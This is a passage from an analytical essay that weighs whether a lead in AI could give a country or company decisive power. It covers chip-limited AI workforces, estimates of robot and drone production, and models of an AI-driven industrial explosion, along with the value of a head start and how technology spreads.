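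These comparisons overstate the gap between the countries, because Huawei is not China's only source of chips. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger. Chinese companies have also rented chips elsewhere in Asia, and imports could quickly increase their supply. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. American export policy may therefore affect the Chinese AI workforce more over the next two years than Huawei's chip production does.

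The United States could run many times more copies of an equally good model than China could, and the shortage of chips would limit China's use of its models even if they were better. But a defender may not need as many AI workers as the leader. At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, Horinger alone could run about 1.2 million, though Huawei's memory shortage might lower that figure. Even if the leader had fifty million, a million capable AI engineers could design many countermeasures.

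### Getting more work from the same chips

The best counterargument is that better software can enlarge the AI workforce without any construction. If engineers halve the computing power a model needs for a task, the same data centre can immediately do twice as much work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that such gains will let a leading company run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its computing capacity. If that is right, a leader would not need new data centres to have a workforce that could transform military research.

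How fast efficiency will improve is very uncertain. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta made this forecast, which covers only one model, to explain how an expensive product would become profitable, and part of the gain could come from cheaper hardware. Epoch AI assumed that chips running GPT-5 achieved only 5–30% of their theoretical speed, which leaves clear room for improvement. Using the chips perfectly would multiply the workforce by roughly 3 to 20, though no real system gets close to that. Better model designs could add more.

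These gains matter most to a leader whose building has stalled, and building could easily stall. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), in their latest quarter five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI builders to announce a spending cut within six months.

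Suppose a leader stops building at the size of Colossus 2 and relies on software alone. A rival starts with the same number of chips and learns each efficiency improvement six months later. It doubles its chips every seven months, the rate at which the largest data centre has grown since 2024. If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, the leader starts with √*g* times as many workers as the rival. The table shows how long the leader stays ahead for three assumed values of *g*.

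| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Leader's workers after one year, from 16 million | Leader's initial advantage | Time until the rival has as many workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 million | 1.4 times | 3.5 months |
| 3 times | 48 million | 1.7 times | 5.5 months |
| 10 times | 160 million | 3.2 times | 12 months |

The leader's workforce grows quickly in every case, but the rival eventually gets the same improvements and has more chips to use them on. Even at the rate Meta hopes for, software alone keeps the leader ahead for only about a year. A leader that also began with ten times as many chips would stay ahead for another 23 months. China would probably struggle to double its chips every seven months, so an American stall might hurt the US less than the table indicates. If the leader kept its methods secret, or if its larger workforce found improvements faster than the rival could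 copy them, the rival might never catch up, however many chips it bought.

Companies often prefer to use efficiency gains to get better AI workers rather than more of them. A larger model, or one that reasons for longer, can use up all the computing power that engineers saved. Searching for improvements also takes chips away from other work, which hurts a leader whose expansion has stalled more than one that is still building. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Google expects its servers to last about six years, so a leader that stopped buying chips altogether would eventually lose capacity.

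More efficient software also adds only mental labour. An AI workforce of any size still needs people or machines to assemble its weapons.

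## Building robots and drones

Factories still have to build every robot from motors, gears and sensors, however good its software is. The "billions of drones" and robot-run factories that Aschenbrenner expects therefore depend on how fast manufacturers can multiply their output once AI has made robots useful.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates in detail how many robots could be made if they suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that buyers would then want as many as anyone could make and that money would be no obstacle. It uses two methods. The first speeds up current growth by as much as past emergencies sped up the production of tanks, aircraft and other goods. The second works out how long the factories would take to build and which parts would run out.

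Robots have not made this leap yet. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) warns that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may still be unreliable at it in everyday use. Most buyers of humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, want them for research or marketing, because the machines can't do much useful work.

### Output today

The table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025. The doubling time is the time in which yearly output doubles.

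| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds and 312 million drones in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in the humanoid figure, since it is much easier to double output from a few hundred machines than from half a million. They trust the quadruped trend more because companies already use these robots for inspection and security. Chinese makers also now sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with the simplest models at about $1,600.

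Humanoid robot output has kept growing fast in 2026. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), makers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) puts the total by the end of September at more than 38,000. Counterpoint expected just over 50,000 for the whole year, which would mean a doubling time of a little over seven months.

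Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ a lot. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted only 19,100 in the first half of the year, whereas the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, as 廖 reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Even the highest count is tiny next to the output of a large car company.

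### How much an emergency speeds up production

Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. For each case, they compared how much yearly output grew before and after the shock. The last column divides the growth after the shock by the growth before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
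| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| World output of attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

They use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 for robots, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. To turn yearly growth into a doubling time, one uses

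doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Quadruped output now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A 2.2-fold speed-up would raise this to about 5, which means output would double every five months. Denain and Rivière's full range of doubling times is 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for drones, arms and wheeled robots.

American aircraft production grew so fast partly because the country already had a huge car industry to convert. It had almost no synthetic rubber industry, and building one took four years even with massive government funding and wartime urgency. The aircraft figures are therefore a poor guide for a country with few suitable factories to convert.

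Ukraine's drone industry grew out of small workshops. Its main product is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers using video from its camera. These drones appeared at the front in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery ammunition, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), and more than 160 Ukrainian companies now make them. Travis Metz, the Pentagon official in charge of building an American drone industry, expects Ukraine to make six to seven million in 2026.

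The table's speed-up of 1.2 seems too low for an industry that grew from almost nothing to millions of drones within three years, but a world average may hide faster growth in one country at war. Ukraine's defence ministry says that drone deliveries so far in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, as Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports. However, deliveries to one ministry can grow faster than production. Analysts cited in TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) expected total output to rise only from 4 million in 2025 to 5 or 6 million.

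The number of drones can grow faster than the number of walking robots because workers can assemble drones without a purpose-built factory, and drones don't need the precision gears used in a humanoid's joints. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short eventually, but propellers are fairly easy to make.

### Building the factories

Humanoids and quadrupeds do need proper factories. Tesla started trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground, and Denain and Rivière think China would need at least six to nine months to build a robot factory, even with unlimited money. A new factory more usually takes ten to twelve months in China and over two years in most Western countries.

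A Western company could save time by converting a car plant, which takes six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric cars. Conversion saves less time in China, because builders there can put up a new factory almost as quickly.

To estimate how many factories a large robot industry would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American company Agility Robotics plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that it can really reach only 60% of this target, or roughly 0.09 humanoids per square foot. For 10 million humanoids a year, around 600 times the output of 2025, manufacturers would need

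10,000,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ **110 million square feet**

That is about the floor space of 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, one of the largest car plants in the world. RoboFab is a weak basis for this figure, since it makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. If its output never exceeded 500, the same calculation would give 1.4 billion square feet, or some 250 such plants. But car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, and a car is much larger than a humanoid, so 0.09 robots per square foot seems reasonable for a mature factory.

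Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The planned staff for RoboFab is 500. With the same number of workers per square foot, the plants would need nearly 800,000 people, although larger factories should need fewer per square foot. China or the United States could find that many workers in an emergency and train most of them during construction.

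### The gears that run out first

Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A precision reducer is a compact set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, depending on its design.

Most other parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are much scarcer. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits heavily loaded joints such as thighs. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six of these and four cycloidal reducers, another type common in elbows, of which the world makes about 2 million. Both types give the same limit:

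3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = **500,000 humanoids a year**

The world's supply of reducers would limit the output of humanoids to about 30 times the 2025 level, or roughly ten times what Counterpoint expects for 2026. The limit for quadrupeds is about 750,000. Both figures assume that robot makers get every reducer in the world, which they won't, because other industries need them too. If reducers became plentiful, torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and a type of screw used in robot limbs would run short at 1.5 million. These limits may be too low because public data on output are poor.

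Reducers are far easier to make than advanced chips because they need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Existing expansion plans should at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that in an emergency, output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

The number of reducers a robot needs depends heavily on the design of its hands. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (motor-driven moving parts) in each hand, according to the study, and if other makers built hands this complex, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Better AI might reduce the need for such complex hands. The company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision work with simple grippers by improving the software. A leader in AI might therefore be able to make useful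 robots with cheaper hardware, which would ease the shortage without new gear factories.

### What the world could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027 and estimate how many robots per year the world could be producing by the end of 2030.

| Type | Clearly achievable or within reach | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
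| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

An estimate based only on growth rates from past emergencies would be 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower figures assume that manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for suppliers to expand, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Without any surge in demand, the market research firm IDC expects just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026).

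The cost of mass-producing humanoid robots would not be prohibitive. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid now costs about $100,000 and that perhaps 10,000 are made a year. He assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles. After ten doublings, production would reach about 10 million a year and each robot would cost about $11,000. A year's output would then cost $110 billion, about 15% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. Todd reports that cost reductions per doubling in other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a year's output would cost about $600 billion.

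Ten million humanoids would replace only a small fraction of the billions of people who do physical work, even if each robot worked three shifts. They would be enough to staff a large arms industry, but a leader that began from nothing would need years to build them, and the measured American lead over China is four to nine months. Drones are much better suited to a lead of that length, because their production can rise steeply in the first year.

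### Who has the factories

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The American makers Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that China now has more than 140 companies making humanoids.

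This lead is less impressive than the percentage makes it look. In the first half of 2026, Counterpoint found that over 60% of humanoids went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and only 13% into manufacturing. Most of the growth since then has come from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and making robots for these places doesn't make a country a military power.

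Industrial robots, most of them arms, are better evidence of manufacturing strength because factories already depend on them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, slightly above Denain and Rivière's estimate. Chinese factories installed 354,000 of these, or 59%, and American factories about 38,500. But foreign companies supplied 45% of the robots installed in China, so Chinese companies make a smaller share of the world's robots than Chinese factories install.

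Ukraine, the leading producer of attack drones, has no frontier AI company. Stone reports in *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime drone output* that the Pentagon's $1.1 billion drone programme will have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027. Ukraine makes that many in about twelve days. Metz expects the United States to catch up eventually, and says that going from zero to 200,000 is much harder than growing from there. To speed this up, the Pentagon requires the Ukrainian companies in its competition to move some production to the United States before they can win future orders.

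China's own drone output is uncertain. TechRadar gives the usual estimate as about 2 million a year, nearly all simple civilian models. Adding Ukraine's 4 million still leaves 10 million of Denain and Rivière's world total for 2025 unexplained. Russia accounts for only 1.2 to 1.8 million of these, according to a Ukrainian intelligence estimate in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026). Analysts may be using very different definitions of a drone.

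China's position in parts is clearer. Metz estimated that "the vast majority" of the drones the Pentagon bought in an earlier phase probably contained Chinese motors. The Pentagon later banned such motors and set a goal of "a wholly domestic" supply chain. This makes growth harder in the short run but removes a dependence that China could exploit in a crisis. Humanoids show a similar pattern. The Chinese maker UBTECH says that over 93% of the supply chain for its newest factory robot is Chinese, according to UDN's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* (2026). The United States could also buy reducers from Japan, whose established makers now face pressure from cheaper Chinese competitors.

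### What more factories give a rival

Suppose an American company gets AI good enough for a useful robot at month 0, and a Chinese competitor gets the same AI seven months later, the average Chinese lag. If the American company builds a new factory, it starts production at month 24 at the earliest. The Chinese company needs six to nine months, so it starts between months 13 and 16, at least eight months before the American one.

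If the American company converts a car plant instead, it starts between months 6 and 10 and keeps a head start of three to ten months. So the outcome depends heavily on whether the leader has suitable plants and whether its government can get them converted quickly. Both companies would also need reducers and motors, and the Chinese one would have many of its suppliers nearby.

The rival's existing output matters too. Suppose the leader starts with a ninth of the rival's robot output, about the ratio of American to Chinese robot installations, and better AI lets it double its output every five months while the rival takes eight. The leader would need about three and a half years to catch up. During that time the rival could build more robots, and more of whatever simple countermeasures it needed, even if each machine was worse.

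However, robots that look identical may not be equally useful. If only the leader's software could make a humanoid do factory work, the rival's larger stock of humanoids would be of little use until the rival obtained similar software. The leader could also buy the rival's robots in peacetime and run its own AI on them, if the rival was willing to sell.

### What could make production faster or slower

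Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the whole world could make, but no single state would control all of that production. A leading state without access to Chinese factories and parts would get far fewer. If it controlled a tenth of world production, it would get 500,000 to 1 million humanoids instead of 5 to 10 million.

The estimates are also too low for a world with very advanced AI because they mostly leave out robots building more robots, which would speed up production once large numbers of them were at work. This would probably make little difference to the first factories, which need only tens or hundreds of thousands of workers and can be staffed by people. It could matter a great deal later, when an industry far larger than today's would otherwise run out of workers.

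They also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything. Superhuman AI could speed up production from the first day by planning construction better, finding new suppliers or designing robots that need fewer scarce parts. A new factory takes over two years in the West and as little as six months in China, which means much of the Western delay can't be physically necessary. But some of it may come from permits and local opposition, which a government can remove more easily than even a superhuman engineer can.

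If superhuman management cut the leader's doubling time from five months to one, the leader would catch up from a ninth of its rival's output in under four months instead of three and a half years. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a superintelligence could start with biological robots and have them build the first giant factories and mines. Nobody has built a biological robot that can do construction work. A doubling time of one month is also six times faster than the humanoid trend, which started from almost nothing. For ordinary factories to grow that fast, AI would have to speed up the whole supply chain, including the makers of gears, motors and machine tools.

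## Whether an automated economy could outgrow its rivals

A country that doubled its factories today would not have enough people to staff them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this is why economies put so little of their output into growth. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out machines and buildings.

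Robots able to do every job in mines and factories and on building sites would remove this limit, because they could also make more robots. The result would be an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical output once machines can build and staff more factories. Aschenbrenner expects this growth to put the leader's economy far ahead of everyone else's. Whether that happens would depend on how fast output doubles, how much later a rival starts, and how easily the rival can buy or copy what the leader has.

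### From AI managers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages in *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 "rough research note" for the research organisation Forethought.

Before robots are good enough to replace manual workers, AI could direct those workers. They would wear phones or other sensors, and the AI would advise each of them in real time, redesign whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

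2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or **about 10 times today's output**

A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. If AI took over office work, the number of manual workers could double.

Tenfold seems too high, because the best firms may owe much of their success to better machines or locations, which other firms can't get from advice alone. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials. But this stage requires no robots, so a leader could begin it during a lead of a few months, and even a doubling of output would be an enormous gain.

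In the next stage, robots do all the physical work. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it, the doubling time might be about a year. The method they trust more compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need

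5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ **2.1 years**

to produce as much capital as they already had. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, which gives 6 to 12 months. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh it.

Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do about $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of new factories for so many robots lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers shorten it to about one. Elsewhere in the same appendix they settle on "a few years", so the one-year figure is very uncertain.

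Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience and robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, as in the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, there are 512 times the original number of robots, and the next doubling takes about six weeks.

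The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build almost anything. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. These animals prove that complicated things can reproduce this quickly, but they don't have to manufacture machine tools, and nobody has yet built even a slow factory that can reproduce itself without people.

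### A growth rate from government statistics

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, bases his estimate on much more detailed data, input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, might list electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

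These tables make it possible to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Let *x* be the list of all industries' yearly outputs. Some of this output is materials and energy that other industries use up (*Ax*), and some replaces worn-out capital (*Dx*). The industries need a total stock of capital *Bx*, so if they all grow at the rate *g*, they must add *gBx* of new capital each year. Together these uses take up the whole output:

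***x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx***

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible *g*, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

In a hypothetical economy with one industry, each dollar of yearly output might require a dollar of capital, use up 30 cents of materials and wear out 10 cents of equipment. That would leave 60 cents for new capital, so the economy would grow 60% a year. With continuous compounding, it would double in ln 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years.

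Using real American figures leads to a similar result. In his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds one obstacle at a time. The table converts his growth rates into output doubling times in months. Each row keeps the obstacles from the rows above it.

| Obstacle added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
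|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The share of output that is consumed rather than reinvested makes the biggest difference to growth, and it depends more on politics than on engineering. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output to keep up with competitors.

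The results are more sensitive to the price of robots than Binder's article suggests. He assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his series, this rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 when plants run day and night.

Energy could also slow growth. By the time the economy had grown fourfold, it would have used up most of the remaining oil. An economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, ignoring construction delays and consumption. In a discussion of the series, Binder agrees that four hours of storage is too little. Another participant suggests that producing advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder doubts this because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he says he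 hasn't investigated it in detail. The objection is serious, at least for the first few doublings, because new chip factories take a long time to build.

There are also reasons to expect faster growth. Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots, and he keeps production methods designed for people. A mine without human workers would not need lunches, offices for managers, cabs for drivers or a payroll system.

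### The first doubling

An economy could not double every year until it had the right mix of industries. The American economy today makes many consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would be 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction would be 20% instead of 5%.

The second part of Binder's series works out how quickly the United States could make this change without lowering anyone's standard of living. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity takes much longer because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If plants keep their present hours, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2, and reaches eight times its original level after 7.7. Running every plant day and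 night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays lengthen it to about four. Binder treats electricity as the best single guide to the size of the whole economy and expects overall production to take several years to double.

This slow start makes a lead much less valuable. Suppose two similar countries follow the path with present hours, and the leader starts two years earlier. After 6.2 years, the leader has quadrupled its electricity output, while the rival, which has been growing for 4.2 years, has about doubled its own. The leader is ahead by 2 to 1, but the rival has had more than six years to respond.

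A country leading in AI could, however, build up its weapons before its whole economy doubled. Weapons are made mostly of metal, machinery and electronics, and some of these industries grow fastest at the beginning. The country could therefore have far more drones than its rival while its total electricity output had barely changed.

Binder's model assumes that robots can already do every job and that investors redirect their money immediately. In practice, both changes would take time. But factories will probably have automated much of their work before AI can do all of it, which would shorten the transition.

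### What a head start is worth

Once two economies are both doubling every *d* years, a simple formula gives the value of a head start. If the leader began *L* years earlier and *s* is the ratio of their outputs at the start, then

**leader's output ÷ rival's output = *s* × 2^(*L*/*d*)**

The table gives this ratio for three head starts and several doubling times.

| Head start | Doubling every 3 years, equal start | Doubling every year, equal start | Doubling every year, rival starts with twice the industry | Doubling every 3 months, equal start |
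|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.08 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 7 months | 1.14 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 1.59 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 256 |

If output doubled every year, America's current measured AI lead of four to nine months would give it 26–68% more output than an equal rival. That would help in a long war but would be nowhere near enough for world domination. The ratio would also stop rising once the rival's own growth explosion began. A leader would need a lead of years or a doubling time of months to pull far ahead.

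The starting ratio matters as much as the head start. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output and China about 20%, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which makes *s* about 1.25. But total output includes restaurants and law firms, and an industrial explosion would depend on factories, where China is much stronger. Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American ones in 2025. If the United States really started with a ninth of China's industry, it would need a head start of

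log₂ 9 ≈ **3.2 years**

just to draw level, with yearly doubling. Robot installations exaggerate the gap, since China's total industrial output is nowhere near nine times America's. Binder also guesses that an automated Chinese economy would grow somewhat faster than an American one, though he couldn't find reliable Chinese data.

A rival that consumes less can catch up even after a late start. Suppose the leader has a two-year head start but reinvests only half of its output, so that it doubles every 20 months, as Binder calculates. When an equal rival begins, the leader is 2.3 times as large. If the rival reinvests everything and doubles every 12 months, it catches up three years later. Authoritarian governments may find it easier to hold down consumption. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill,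 raises the possibility that they could win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI.

The podcast also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. In recent history, national economies have taken roughly 30 years to double. But if economies doubled every year, a country with twice its rival's output would be only one year ahead. That would amount to a 30-year lead in technology only if one year brought as much technical progress as 30 years do now. Faster research could speed up progress that much, but building more factories alone would not.

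### If growth keeps accelerating

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Davidson's main argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is that growth after AGI might become faster and faster, because more output would buy more robots and AI workers, which would produce still more output and better technology. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

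in which *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. A larger starting output makes the denominator shrink sooner, so the bigger economy grows faster and its share of world output rises.

Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, the smaller country needs 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, the smaller country stays 14 years behind. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lag is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 2⁷ = 128 times the size of the smaller one. Without attacking anyone, the larger country would then have more than 99% of their combined output.

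But countries that trade with each other can grow as one economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and everyone else formed a trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that level by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3, and an eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, or 72% of the total. This is weak evidence, since Britain took four centuries and started from a far smaller share. A bloc could reach that level more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50% of world output. Without the European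 Union, their share would be about 35%.

No country can make everything it needs. Without trade, the United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States had over half of world output before the break, it would still have over half afterwards and could grow from there. He thinks a leader might accept this loss if its economy would recover within weeks or months, or might withdraw from trade gradually. It could also threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If output doubled every year, though, recovery would take about 19 months, making the loss much harder to accept.

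Davidson's other argument is that a country could use a temporary lead to claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest could make its lead permanent, even after its rivals had caught up in technology. It is much less clear that claiming these resources would make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might only be able to take 60% of them, particularly if other countries could see what was at stake.

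He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. If it began with $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before others caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the $400 trillion owned by everyone else (2⁹ = 512). He thinks this is unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene. He later raised his estimate of the likelihood because the company's AI might already be far beyond AGI when the nine months began.

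Nuclear deterrence would still limit the power a country could gain from a larger economy. One reply to the essay pointed out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either.

### Whether the technology would spread

Davidson thinks the most serious objection to his growth argument is that followers can copy physical products as well as AI models. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed.

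American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves. AI would provide plenty of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI showing workers in German factories how to build robots. American companies might earn a great deal from this, but the robots and the factories that built the next generation of them would be in Germany. To keep the technology at home, the American government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

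He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to keep others from copying. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their current controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries were shut out. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also make the effort.

History gives some reason to doubt that such controls would last. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, note that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. But people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. Even a control that fails within decades could matter, though, if it holds for two or three years while an automated economy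 doubles every year.

A commenter on Davidson's essay argues that copying would be too slow to help the leader's rivals. If the leader's AI sped up progress a hundredfold, human engineers in other countries would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. At this pace, a six-month lead would amount to 50 years of ordinary progress, and the commenter thinks even a small country might outgrow the rest of the world.

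Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI too, whether their own or bought from American companies. AI that could design a product a hundred times faster could presumably copy one at least as quickly, since it would start with more clues. He added that firms such as ASML could refuse a bad deal and wait for a follower's AI. The commenter answered that the leader could buy such a firm, or get machines from its suppliers instead. Much of their disagreement depends on how good the followers' AI would be during those months. If it is only slightly worse than the leader's, Davidson's reply seems right. If the leader goes through a fast takeoff alone and keeps its best models to itself, the commenter has the stronger case, provided factories can also double within months.

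Members of a winning bloc might also worry that their partners would later outgrow them. If 51% of the world economy could outgrow the other 49%, half of the bloc could then outgrow the other half. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding agreements might overcome this fear. A single country doesn't face this problem if its government can keep it united.

### Tasks that stay human

All of these growth rates depend on machines being able to do every necessary job. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks, in which the slowest are "weak links" that limit total output. Output therefore stays finite even if some tasks can be done in infinite amounts. For example, a country with unlimited steel but too few electricians would still build houses slowly.

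Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the missing tasks. If one task in 20 still needs people, and everyone moves into it, it gets 20 times as many workers. Output can then grow 20-fold before labour runs short:

1 ÷ 0.05 = **20 times**

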